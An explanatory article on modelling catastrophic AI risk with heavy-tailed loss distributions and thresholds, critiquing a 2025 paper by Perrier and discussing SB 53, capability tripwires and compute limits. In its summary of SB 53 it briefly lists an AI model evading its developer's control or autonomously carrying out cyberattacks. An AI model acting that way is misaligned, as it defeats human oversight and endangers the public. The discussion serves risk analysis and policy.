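# Tail events and threshold crossings in models of catastrophic AI risk

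## What are tail events and thresholds, and why describe AI catastrophe with them?

A tail event is a rare outcome at the far end of a probability distribution, much larger than most outcomes. A threshold is a value at which something changes, such as the water level at which a dike overflows. Some researchers use both ideas to describe catastrophic harm from AI. In their view, such harm is unlikely in any given year but could exceed all earlier harm from AI combined. It becomes possible, or much more likely, once a system's ability or the scale of its use passes some point.

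Recent data give some reason to look at the largest harms separately from ordinary ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is a report on how insurers might cover AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human supervision. It compares incidents with usage. From 2023 to 2025 an index of incidents roughly doubled each year while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. But the worst single incidents became more severe. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements from its AI search feature, with tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts at stake. A count of incidents per use would show the fall in frequency but not this rise in severity. Trout and colleagues warn that the incident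 data are noisy and cover a short period, and a few lawsuits are thin evidence of a trend.

### Losses and their tails

The loss, Y, is the harm from an event or over a period, measured in deaths, money or another stated unit. An exceedance curve gives, for each size y, the probability (or yearly rate) of a loss larger than y. Statisticians also call it the survival function. The tail is the part of the curve that covers the largest and rarest losses.

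For catastrophes, what matters most is how fast the curve falls. The table below takes three standard curves, sets each so that a loss above $1 billion has a 1-in-100 chance, and follows them outward. (The normal curve here has its centre at zero.)

| Loss greater than | Normal | Exponential | Power law, ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| $2 billion | 1 in 610,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 400 |
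| $5 billion | 1 in 7 × 10³⁰ | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 2,500 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 2 × 10¹¹⁹ | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 10,000 |

An analyst who had seen only losses below $1 billion might struggle to tell these curves apart. But a $5 billion loss is practically impossible under the normal curve, while under the power law it is 25 times rarer than a $1 billion loss.

A heavy tail falls more slowly than an exponential curve, and a light tail doesn't. The shape parameter, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), measures heaviness. When ξ is positive, the exceedance curve falls like y to the power −1/ξ, so doubling the loss divides the probability of exceeding it by four if ξ is 0.5, but only by two if ξ is 1. When ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit. A ξ of zero covers the exponential curve, the normal curve and others whose tails fall faster than any power (Bingham and Ostaszewski, 2020, *Extremes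 and regular variation*). Some of these tails are still heavier than exponential, including that of the lognormal distribution, a common model for insurance claims.

When ξ is 1 or more, the average loss is infinite. The average equals the area under the exceedance curve. If the curve falls like 1/y, the stretch from $1 billion to $2 billion adds as much area as the stretch from $2 billion to $4 billion, and every further doubling adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit. Real losses are limited by what there is to destroy, but an average calculated with a ceiling depends almost entirely on where the analyst puts it.

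Heavy tails also matter well short of that extreme, because a few events can account for most of the total harm. In flood insurance, a few extreme rainfalls cause more than 90% of a year's economic losses, according to *Extremal Analysis of Flooding Risk and Management* (2021). Trout and colleagues think losses from AI agents could be similarly concentrated if developers and insurers make little effort to control the largest ones. This is a forecast, and nobody has measured ξ for AI losses. They also point out that with a heavy enough tail, an insurer gains nothing by selling more policies, since each one adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium.

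### Frequency and size

The simplest model of rare losses keeps two things apart: how often events happen and how large each one is. Events arrive at random at an average yearly rate λ (lambda), and the size of each comes from one fixed distribution. The total loss over t years is then

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

where N(t) is the random number of events in that time and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are their sizes. This is the compound Poisson model. The count follows the Poisson distribution, the standard one for independent events that arrive at a steady rate, and "compound" refers to the random size attached to each. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, take it from the mathematics of insurance and use it as the starting point for describing catastrophic losses from AI.

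The average yearly loss is then λ times the average size of an event, and events larger than y arrive at a yearly rate of λ times the probability that a single event exceeds y. Suppose serious incidents happen twice a year and each has a 1-in-100 chance of costing more than $1 billion. Losses of that size then arrive at a rate of 0.02 a year, or once in fifty years on average, and the chance of at least one in the next decade is 1 − e^(−0.2), about 18%. A safety measure can change either the rate of events or the distribution of their sizes. Better testing might lower λ without changing the tail of the size distribution, while an emergency shut-off might make very large losses less likely without changing λ.

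The model assumes that λ stays constant, that one event doesn't make another more likely, and that every event's size comes from the same distribution, however many events there are. None of these assumptions fits AI well. By the figures that Trout and colleagues cite, the length of task that agents can finish unaided is doubling about every four months, so both the rate and the sizes of events should change over time. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model can cause losses in many places at once. Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. Bingham and Ostaszewski describe "self-exciting" models, first motivated by earthquake aftershocks, in which each event raises the chance of more.

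It is harder to make up for not knowing how large the losses could be. Carpenter and colleagues stress that nobody can write down a distribution of losses without some idea of what could go wrong, and for the most advanced AI, many of the possible events are ones no analyst has imagined. The past record doesn't help much either. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which applies insurance mathematics to AI subscriptions, finds too little historical loss data on AI catastrophes to estimate how strongly extreme losses occur together. It recommends drawing on cloud outages and similar software failures instead.

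### Four meanings of "threshold"

A severity threshold is the amount of harm above which an event counts as catastrophic. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced AI models, sets a fairly low one. The act's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly gives the same figures.

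Short summaries of the law tend to lose some of this. The 50 people may be injured and not dead. Size alone is also insufficient, because the incident must involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
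- evading the control of its developer or user.

The figures apply to each incident (each Y in the compound Poisson model), not to the yearly total. Thirty separate incidents of $40 million each add up to $1.2 billion, but none of them is a catastrophe under the law.

Other writers set the threshold much higher. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm. Trout and colleagues set the threshold for "societal-scale" losses at $50 billion and expect private insurers to cover almost none of them. The effect of a higher threshold on the probability depends on how heavy the tail is. If the tail is a power law, a loss above $50 billion is 2,500 times less likely than one above $1 billion when ξ is 0.5, but only 50 times less likely when ξ is 1. Two people who quote different probabilities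 of "catastrophe" may therefore agree on the distribution of losses and differ only in their thresholds.

A statistical threshold is a cut-off that an analyst picks when fitting the tail to data. Only losses above it enter the fit, since the many small ones carry little information about the large ones and can distort the result. Too high a cut-off leaves too few cases; too low a cut-off lets ordinary events back in. *Coastal flood implications of 1.5 °C, 2.0 °C, and 2.5 °C* (2017), for example, uses the 99th percentile of daily maximum sea levels. For a wide class of distributions, losses above a high enough cut-off u approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

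P(Y > y, given Y > u) = (1 + ξ(y − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β is the scale parameter and ξ is the shape parameter from before. The threshold u doesn't mark any event in the world, and another analyst could choose a different value for the same data.

A critical point, by contrast, belongs to the system under study. Imagine a marble resting in a dip on a slope. As someone slowly tilts the slope, the dip gets shallower but the marble hardly moves. At a certain tilt, the dip vanishes and the marble rolls away. The tilt is the control parameter, written α, and its value when the dip vanishes is the critical point. In the simplest model, the height of the slope at position x is x³/3 + αx. While α is negative, the slope has a dip at x = √(−α) and a crest at x = −√(−α). They are 4 units apart when α is −4 and 2 units apart when α is −1. When α reaches 0, they meet and disappear, which mathematicians call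 a fold.

Finally, a capability threshold is a level of AI ability, named in a company policy or a law, at which extra safeguards become mandatory. SB 53 leaves companies to set these levels. Under the codified text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law also contains a figure that people often call a threshold, 10²⁶ computing operations, but this measures the computation used to train a model and determines which models the law covers.

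All four can turn up in one analysis, as in this invented case. Copies of a single AI model trade electricity for many companies, and their share of trades is the control parameter. Below 60%, other traders buy when the copies sell, and prices recover from a shock. Above 60%, the critical point, sales by some copies set off sales by the rest, and prices do not recover. The developer's safety policy also sets a capability threshold, which requires a monitoring team and an emergency stop for any model that can trade for a week without human approval. The current model crossed this threshold last spring, when the copies' share was 35%, and the market behaved no differently the next day.

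An analyst wants to know how often this trading will lose more than $1 billion in one incident, a severity threshold borrowed from SB 53 (though an honest trading mistake might well not meet the law's conduct requirement). Of the 400 incidents recorded over four years, 20 exceeded the analyst's statistical threshold of $5 million, or five a year. Fitting the model to those 20 gives a ξ of 0.5 and a β of $5 million. By the formula above, each of them had about a 1-in-10,000 chance of exceeding $1 billion, so a loss of that size should come about once in 2,000 years. If ξ were 0.8 instead, it should come about once in 114 years. All 400 incidents come from a market in which the copies' share was below 60%, so neither estimate would describe the market if the share passed that point.

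### Where the parts come from

The statistics of extremes gained much of its standing from work on floods. Before 1953 the Dutch mostly built dikes three feet higher than the worst flood on record, according to *Optimization of multiple storm surge risk mitigation strategies for an Island City* (2018). That year a storm surge killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. The government formed the Delta Commission, which turned to the mathematician David van Dantzig. He used tide-gauge records to estimate how often the sea would exceed a given height, and looked for the dike height that minimized the combined cost of building and flooding. His model already combined a tail with a threshold, because he assumed that flood damage was zero until water breached or topped the dike and total after that.

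Much of the theory was older. In 1928 Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett showed that, as a sample grows, the distribution of its suitably rescaled maximum can approach only three families, which correspond to positive, zero and negative ξ. In the 1970s hydrologists developed the method of fitting only the values above a cut-off, and Bingham and Ostaszewski trace its theoretical justification to a 1975 result by James Pickands. Insurers, who must hold enough capital to survive their worst years, use the same tools.

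Critical points come from a separate branch of mathematics. The mathematician René Thom founded catastrophe theory in the 1960s to classify the ways that smooth changes in a system's conditions can cause sudden jumps in its state. "Catastrophe" here means the jump, whether or not it does any harm. Christopher Zeeman made the theory famous in the 1970s by applying it well outside physics, including to a dog that switches suddenly from frightened to angry. Critics soon objected that many of these applications rested on far-fetched assumptions, and the theory became less common in applied work. The same objection applies to AI, so anyone who uses the theory there has to show that the system has a stable state that can disappear as conditions change.

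Elija Perrier, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, brought the two branches together for AI in March 2025 in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*. Perrier (2025) argues that, under certain conditions, the probability of passing a critical point and the probability of an extreme loss are nearly equal. The paper is short and contains no data. Perrier does not settle what α would stand for in practice, but suggests computing resources, "agenticness" or the strength of attacks on a system's safeguards.

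How useful it is to describe AI catastrophe with tail events and thresholds depends on three questions. Do AI systems have critical points, and does crossing one lead to extreme losses? Can anyone estimate the tail of the loss distribution when few or no catastrophes have happened? Does this approach work better than the alternatives? One alternative is to calculate expected harm by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. Another is the scenario method, which writes out a path from cause to harm and assigns a probability to each step. There is no accepted standard for comparing these approaches. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling.

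## Does crossing a threshold by itself produce extreme losses?

Crossing a critical point does not by itself give losses a heavy tail, though it can cause a sudden, large loss. The tail depends on how the loss varies past the critical point and on how the control parameter varies. Perrier (2025) tries to prove a closer link for AI. The proof contains errors, but one useful result still holds. Physicists also know several ways in which thresholds produce power laws, though none works the way Perrier's model does.

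### The model and its theorem

Perrier represents an AI system's state by a single number x, which could measure how misaligned the system is. The system settles in a dip of a function V(x), like the marble on the tilting slope. The shape of V depends on the control parameter α, which varies at random and sometimes exceeds the critical point, written c here.

While α is below c, the system stays in a safe state near x = 0 and the loss is zero. At c that state disappears and the system jumps to a new one, far from zero. The loss is then g(x), the harm caused by state x. A simple choice is g(x) = |x|^p. If p is 1, harm is proportional to |x|, and if p is 2, doubling |x| quadruples the harm.

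The theorem concerns very large losses. It assumes that for each large y there is a margin η(y) (the Greek letter eta) such that

P(Y > y) = P(α ≥ c + η(y))

and that this margin shrinks to zero as y grows. Perrier concludes that limiting the probability of a very large loss is in effect the same as limiting the probability of crossing c. A further part of the theorem covers new states that grow as a power of the distance past c, and here the conclusion is that losses have a power-law tail.

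If this were true, a developer could calculate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened by measuring α, without any data on losses. We can check it by choosing a rule for the loss past c and calculating the exceedance curve.

### A jump of fixed size

Take V = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − ax, where a is the control parameter. This is the cusp catastrophe with one of its two control parameters held fixed. When a is 0, the curve has dips at x = −1 and x = 1 and a crest between them at x = 0. Suppose the system starts in the left-hand dip.

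The curve's slope is x³ − x − a, and its dips and crest lie where the slope is zero. As a rises, the left-hand dip and the crest move towards each other until they meet at x = −1/√3, about −0.58, when a reaches 2/(3√3), about 0.385. The left-hand dip then disappears and the system rolls into the remaining one, at x = 2/√3, about 1.15, so a tiny increase in a moves the state by about 1.73.

This is a real threshold with a real jump, but the jump is the same size every time. If each crossing costs a fixed amount L, then

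- P(Y > y) = P(α ≥ c) for every y below L;
- P(Y > y) = 0 for every y from L upwards.

The exceedance curve is flat up to the loss L and then drops to zero. L might be catastrophic, for example $500 billion, but no larger loss is possible, so the tail isn't heavy. Knowing that a threshold exists gives no information about how large L is.

After the jump, the state in this example keeps rising as a increases, but slowly. It reaches 2 only when a is 6, and 3 only when a is 24. Suppose a is normally distributed around zero and the critical point is three standard deviations from zero. The probability that the state jumps to 1.15 or beyond is then 1 in 741. The probability that it exceeds 1.19 is about 1 in 18,000, and the probability that it exceeds 1.32 is about 1 in 90 trillion.

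L could also be random. In the invented electricity market, a lasting fall in prices would cost more in a week when traders hold large positions. If L is independent of α, the exceedance curve is the chance of crossing multiplied by the chance that L exceeds y. Any heavy tail then comes from L, and the threshold only scales the curve down.

### A loss that grows past the critical point

Now suppose that the new state grows as (α − c)^m, so that the loss is (α − c)^(mp), multiplied by some constant k. In many simple models of a fold m is 1/2. A loss above y then requires α to exceed c by at least (y/k)^(1/(mp)), and so

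P(Y > y) = P(α > c + (y/k)^(1/(mp)))

The right-hand side depends on the tail of α. If α is normally distributed and mp is 1, the loss has a normal tail too. Larger values of mp stretch the tail, and once mp is above 2 it falls more slowly than an exponential curve. The tail is then heavy in the broad sense, but it isn't a power law and ξ is still zero. Statisticians call such a curve a stretched exponential. Its average and variance are finite, as the physicist Didier Sornette (2007) notes in *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems*, though over a limited range of sizes it can look much like a power law. With m at 1/2, the tail is this heavy only if p is above 4, which means that doubling the state multiplies the harm by more than 16.

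If α has a power-law tail, so does the loss, and the loss's shape parameter ξ is mp times that of α. If α has a ξ of 0.4, for example, the loss has a ξ of 0.2 when mp is 1/2. When mp is 3, the loss has a ξ of 1.2 and its average is infinite. A steep enough response can therefore make a moderate tail dangerous, but it can't create a power law from a normally distributed α.

### A loss that is largest at the critical point

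One kind of response does create a power law out of an ordinary α. Suppose that the new state is infinite at c and shrinks as α moves past it, as (α − c)^(−m). The loss is then k(α − c)^(−mp), and it exceeds y only when α lies in a narrow band just above c, of width (k/y)^(1/(mp)). If f(c) is the probability density of α at the critical point, meaning its probability per unit of α, then for large y

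P(Y > y) ≈ f(c) × (k/y)^(1/(mp))

The exceedance curve falls like y^(−1/(mp)), so ξ = mp. This holds whether α has a light or heavy tail, because only its density near c enters the formula.

This mechanism is well known and doesn't need a critical point. Newman (2005) derives it in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, under the heading of inverses of quantities. Some researchers had found that relative changes in the length of hospital waiting lists follow a power law, and took this as a sign that the lists regulate themselves. Sornette (2001), in *Mechanism for Powerlaws without Self-Organization*, gives a simpler explanation. A relative change is a change divided by the length of the list, so it can be huge when the list is nearly empty. This arithmetic gives exactly the observed exponent, which corresponds to a ξ of 1.

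The exponent also depends on how often α comes close to c. If the density of α falls linearly to zero at c, ξ is mp/2 instead of mp.

The table compares the three kinds of response. In each column, α is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the critical point is 3, so the chance of crossing is 1 in 741. The growing loss is $1 billion × (α − 3). The diverging loss is $1 billion divided by the square root of (α − 3), which gives a ξ of 0.5.

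| Loss greater than | Fixed jump of $5 billion | Growing loss | Diverging loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 741 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 759 |
| $2 billion | 1 in 741 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 1,300 |
| $10 billion | impossible | 1 in 1.6 × 10³⁸ | 1 in 23,000 |
| $100 billion | impossible | 1 in 10²³⁰⁶ | 1 in 2.3 million |

So the same threshold, crossed equally often, is compatible with almost any tail. The diverging loss is also largest just above the threshold. An α of 3.0001 produces a loss of $100 billion, while an α of 4 produces a loss of only $1 billion. That suits a phenomenon like resonance, where an engine shakes violently at one speed and runs smoothly above it. It seems a poor fit for most of what α could represent in AI, because one would expect more computing power or a stronger attack to do more harm.

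### Where the proof fails

The main error is that the two sides of the theorem's equation approach different limits as y grows. On the right-hand side, η(y) shrinks to zero, which leaves the chance of crossing c, and Perrier assumes that this chance is positive. The left-hand side is the chance of a loss above y, which must approach zero if the loss is always finite. With the numbers in the table, the equation would give a probability of about 1 in 741 to a loss larger than all the wealth in the world.

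The error comes from an inequality that points the wrong way. The proof assumes that the new state becomes infinite as α comes down towards c. That is the diverging loss, for which the largest losses occur when α is *less* than c + η(y), not more. The correct statement is

P(Y > y) = P(c < α < c + η(y))

and this does tend to zero. It no longer supports Perrier's conclusion, however, because the chance of a very large loss can now be thousands of times smaller than the chance of crossing.

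Later in the proof, Perrier allows the new state to follow either a negative or a positive power of the distance past c, and continues with the positive one, so the loss grows with that distance. The margin becomes η(y) ≈ Cy^(1/(mp)), which increases without limit as y grows, although the theorem requires it to shrink to zero. No single response therefore satisfies both parts of the theorem.

The paper then sets ξ to 1/(mp). The correct value is mp for a diverging loss, and mp times the shape parameter of α for a growing loss. If m = 1/2 and p = 1, the paper's rule gives a ξ of 2, where the average loss is infinite and a loss ten times larger is only about three times rarer. The correct value for a diverging loss is 0.5, where the average is finite and a loss ten times larger is a hundred times rarer.

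The worked example has a separate problem. Perrier uses V = x³ − αx, whose slope is 3x² − α. This function has a dip, at x = √(α/3), only when α is positive. So the system has no safe state below the critical point α = 0, though the model needs one there. Above that point, the stable state moves smoothly away from zero without a jump, reaching 0.1 when α is 0.03 and 1 when α is 3. Reversing the sign of α puts the safe state on the correct side, but a cubic has only one dip, so a system that leaves it has no other stable state to move to. The quartic above has the second dip that the model requires.

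Perrier posted the paper on 23 March 2025 and revised it three days later. The revised version, which is the latest, contains all of these errors.

Part of the confusion may arise because "power law" can refer to either a relation or a distribution, which Sornette wrote in 2007 are not the same. The square root in a fold is a relation. It gives the state for each value of α, but not how often each value occurs. The scaling laws of deep learning, which Perrier cites as background for sudden jumps, are also relations. They describe how a model's error falls smoothly as its size and computing power grow.

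### How thresholds produce power laws in physics

The best-understood examples involve events that trigger other events. Suppose one rolling grain of sand dislodges, on average, R₀ others, each of which can dislodge more. The symbol comes from epidemiology, where it is the average number of people whom one patient infects. Bouchaud (2024), in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, sets out what happens as R₀ rises. The average avalanche contains 1/(1 − R₀) grains, which is 10 when R₀ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The probability of an avalanche of exactly S grains is, for large S, proportional to

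S^(−3/2) × exp(−(1 − R₀)²S)

When R₀ is well below 1, the exponential factor makes very large avalanches practically impossible. At the critical point, R₀ = 1, that factor equals one, leaving a pure power law. The exceedance curve then falls like 1/√S, so ξ = 2.

This requires R₀ to be almost exactly 1, and Newman thinks it unlikely that real systems would be at that point by chance. One answer is that some systems move there by themselves, which physicists call self-organized criticality. In a simple model of a forest, trees fill empty land until they form one connected mass, a fire burns it down, and the trees grow back, so the forest stays near the critical density.

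Sornette (1994), in *Sweeping of an instability*, argued that many reported cases of self-organized criticality have a simpler cause. A control parameter moves slowly towards an instability, and the fluctuations grow as it approaches. The pooled events from the whole approach follow a power law, even though the system spends very little time near the critical point.

In the sandpile, avalanches of size S are likely only while 1 − R₀ is smaller than about 1/√S. If R₀ rises at a steady pace, the pile is in that range for a share of the time proportional to 1/√S. Multiplying S^(−3/2) by this share gives S^(−2), so the exceedance curve falls like 1/S and ξ is 1. Bouchaud gets the same result from a model in which sand keeps steepening the pile until a landslide flattens it.

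In this account the power law comes mostly from the safe side of the critical point, where Perrier's model has no losses. Crossing that point adds a separate hump at the far end of the distribution, because once R₀ is above 1, an avalanche may never stop by itself, and only the size of the pile limits it. Some researchers call these runaway avalanches "dragon kings". They resemble the fixed jump, with L set by the size of the whole system. An analyst who extended the power law from smaller avalanches would miss the hump and underestimate how often the whole pile collapses.

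The nearest equivalent in AI would be agents that pass errors to one another, with R₀ as the average number of further failures each failure causes. This would be a better starting point than a single state x, but it is still an analogy. Bouchaud warns that such comparisons may be misleading even in economics, where people have studied these cascades for decades.

The type of threshold matters too. The sandpile has a continuous transition, in which the typical avalanche size grows without limit as R₀ approaches 1. The quartic example has an abrupt transition, in which the system switches from one distinct state to another. Such sudden jumps are what make thresholds alarming, but Sornette found in 1994 that near an abrupt transition the power law holds only up to a maximum size, which is larger when the parts of the system influence one another over longer distances.

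The folds of catastrophe theory do produce power-law tails in one setting. Sunlight passing through rippling water forms bright lines, called caustics, on the floor of a swimming pool, and twinkling starlight has a similar origin. Near the simplest caustic, a fold, the brightness of the light rays grows as one over the square root of the distance to the line. This is a diverging response with mp = 1/2, so very bright flashes have ξ = 0.5. *Universal twinkling exponents for spectral fluctuations associated with mixed chaology* (Berry, Keating and Schomerus, 2000) predicts comparable behaviour for the energy levels of certain quantum systems, where the largest fluctuations come from points at which orbits collide and either change form or vanish.

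This is close to what Perrier wanted to show, but the mechanism differs. The density of rays diverges at a caustic, but no system jumps to a distant state. The divergence is also an idealization, because light has a finite wavelength, which blurs the caustic and keeps its brightness finite. Berry and colleagues explain that the fluctuations in the quantum case also rise to a large but finite value.

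A heavy tail doesn't by itself show that a system crossed a threshold. Sornette's 2007 survey lists fourteen mechanisms that can produce power laws, and many need no critical point. In one of these, things that are already large grow faster, as when popular websites attract more links. If AI models gained users this way, a few would have most of the users, and losses from model failures could have a heavy tail even if no system crossed a threshold. Newman thinks most observed power laws probably don't come from critical points.

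### What the chance of crossing can still be used for

One step of the proof is sound. In Perrier's model a loss can occur only if α reaches the critical point, so for every positive y

P(Y > y) ≤ P(α ≥ c)

The chance of any loss is at most the chance of crossing the threshold. This bound holds for all three kinds of response and requires no data on losses. It also supports the paper's advice to find the parameters that matter and keep them away from their critical values.

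Suppose α is normally distributed and the threshold c is three standard deviations above α's average. The chance of crossing c is 0.13%, so the chance of a catastrophe is at most 0.13%. If the average rises by one standard deviation, c is only two standard deviations above it, and the upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe rises to 2.3%, about 17 times as high.

These figures assume that α is normally distributed. If an analyst knows only its average and standard deviation, the probability of crossing the threshold could be as high as 20% when the threshold is two standard deviations from the average, and 10% when it is three. For a distance of k standard deviations, the upper limit is 1/(1 + k²). The analyst still has to estimate a tail, but it is now the tail of α rather than of the losses, and α may be easier to observe.

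The limit is also a poor estimate of how likely a large loss is. For the growing loss in the table, the chance of crossing is 1 in 741, while the chance of losing more than $2 billion is 1 in 3.5 million. A regulator who used the first number to estimate the second would overestimate the risk by a factor of almost 5,000.

Other gaps understate the risk, and they are more worrying. The 0.13% applies to a single draw of α. If α is drawn independently every week, the chance of at least one crossing in a year is about 7% at three standard deviations and about 70% at two. One crossing may do lasting damage, because the system need not return to its earlier state when α falls again. In the quartic example, a system that has jumped to the right-hand dip stays there until a drops to −0.385. Perrier's formula, by contrast, resets the loss to zero as soon as α is back below c.

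Random shocks to the state itself can also push a system out of its dip before the dip disappears. When a is 0.3, below the critical value of 0.385, the crest is only a tenth as high above the left-hand dip as it was when a was 0, so a shock that was harmless before may now carry the system over. Losses can then happen without α ever reaching c, and the chance of crossing c is no longer an upper limit on the chance of losses. To restore an upper limit, an analyst would have to replace c with a lower value, at which the crest is still high enough to keep likely shocks from carrying the system over.

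## Does danger really jump at a capability threshold, and can the jump be seen in time?

Danger can rise steeply while ability improves smoothly, without any critical point. Most plans to cause great harm have many steps, and the chance of completing them all grows much faster than the chance of completing any one. A capability threshold is a line that a company or a legislature draws on this curve. Tests can show roughly where a model stands, but they are too imprecise to pinpoint when it crosses a threshold, and some harms may build up without any such crossing.

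### How smooth progress produces a steep rise

Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps and every step must succeed. If an AI agent completes each step with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole attack with probability p¹⁰. The table also shows the probability for 32 steps, the length of a simulated attack on a company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test models.

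| Reliability per step | All 10 steps succeed | All 32 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| 70% | 2.8% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 80% | 11% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 35% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% |

When the reliability of each step rises from 50% to 90%, the chance of completing ten steps rises more than 350-fold. That chance rises smoothly, so the danger threshold depends on how much risk a person will tolerate. Someone who finds a 1% chance of success intolerable would put the threshold at a reliability of 63%, and someone who tolerates up to 10% would put it at 79%.

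Real attacks differ from this model in both directions. If an agent with 70% reliability per step can try each step twice, its reliability rises to 91% and its chance of completing ten steps rises from 2.8% to 39%. Averages can also mislead. If half of all attackers have a reliability of 90% and half have 50%, the average is still 70%, but 17% of ten-step attacks succeed instead of 2.8%.

A single hard step limits the overall chance of success. If one of the ten steps stays at 5%, raising the other nine from 50% to 90% lifts the overall chance from 1 in 10,000 to about 2%, and no further progress on those nine can lift it above 5%. If a later model also reaches 90% on the hard step, the overall chance would rise from about 2% to 35%, a real jump in danger from an improvement in one skill.

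Wider use can also make danger jump, even if the model doesn't improve. If a dangerous failure happens once in a million uses, the chance of seeing at least one is 10% after 100,000 uses, 63% after a million and 95% after three million. A service that grows from 100,000 uses a day to ten million goes from one failure every ten days to ten failures a day. More attempts also lead to more successful attacks. If a thousand people try the ten-step attack, about one succeeds when each step is 50% reliable, 28 at 70% and 350 at 90%.

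### Where companies and laws draw the line

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares limits on training computation, on capability and on risk itself. Developers can measure and forecast computation early, but it predicts harm only loosely, so Koessler and colleagues would use it as a filter for choosing which models to examine. The EU's AI Act applies such a filter by presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Capabilities predict harm better than computation does and are easier to test than risk, so they can trigger extra safeguards.

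A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. American aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator regards a plant's yearly risk of killing a given member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues consider such limits the most principled kind, but they argue that AI risk estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions, and that a strict limit would tempt companies to underestimate their risks. They recommend using a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold, and then relying mainly on the capability threshold.

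In the ten-step model, a regulator that accepts a 1% chance of success per attempt would require safeguards once reliability at each step reaches 63%. It is harder to estimate what the model takes as given, such as the number of steps, how many people will try and how much harm follows a success. Some of those numbers can only come from experts' forecasts. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should model and estimate systemic risk with "state of the art" methods, but the Code doesn't define those methods, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

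Companies mostly write their thresholds as descriptions of what a model could help someone do. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) quotes examples from that year. Google's framework referred to "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats", and Anthropic wrote of access that would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm". The companies have since revised these documents but kept the basic design, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described in a 2025 technical report. A developer names in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, and then tests for them.

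Words like "significantly" and "substantially" make a threshold vague. Karnofsky proposes pairing each threshold, which he calls a tripwire, with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through the whole of a harmless task as difficult as making such a weapon. Limit evals are slow and expensive, but developers can use them to design cheaper tests. If a model fails an easier test of a skill the limit eval requires, it is probably far from the tripwire. A model that passes the limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, since a controlled test differs from real conditions. But no practical test could then show this, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should act as if the model had crossed the tripwire.

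His tripwires also concern the tail of the loss distribution. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. He expects people to respond to early incidents, so a capability useful for fraud, for example, may not qualify if banks would improve their defences before losses grew that large.

### Why training computation is a poor marker

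A limit on computation works only if more capable models need more computation to train. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act start to apply. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, noted that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

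Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in a post that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Kaplan thinks a developer could remain at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, although computation is still perhaps the most important resource for research. Part of the change comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* (2025) estimated that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 model used less than 10% as much computation as the initial training of GPT-4o. That addition would barely count toward a limit on total computation, though it raised ability a great deal.

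Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. That would cover more models for now, but further gains in efficiency would make it less effective too.

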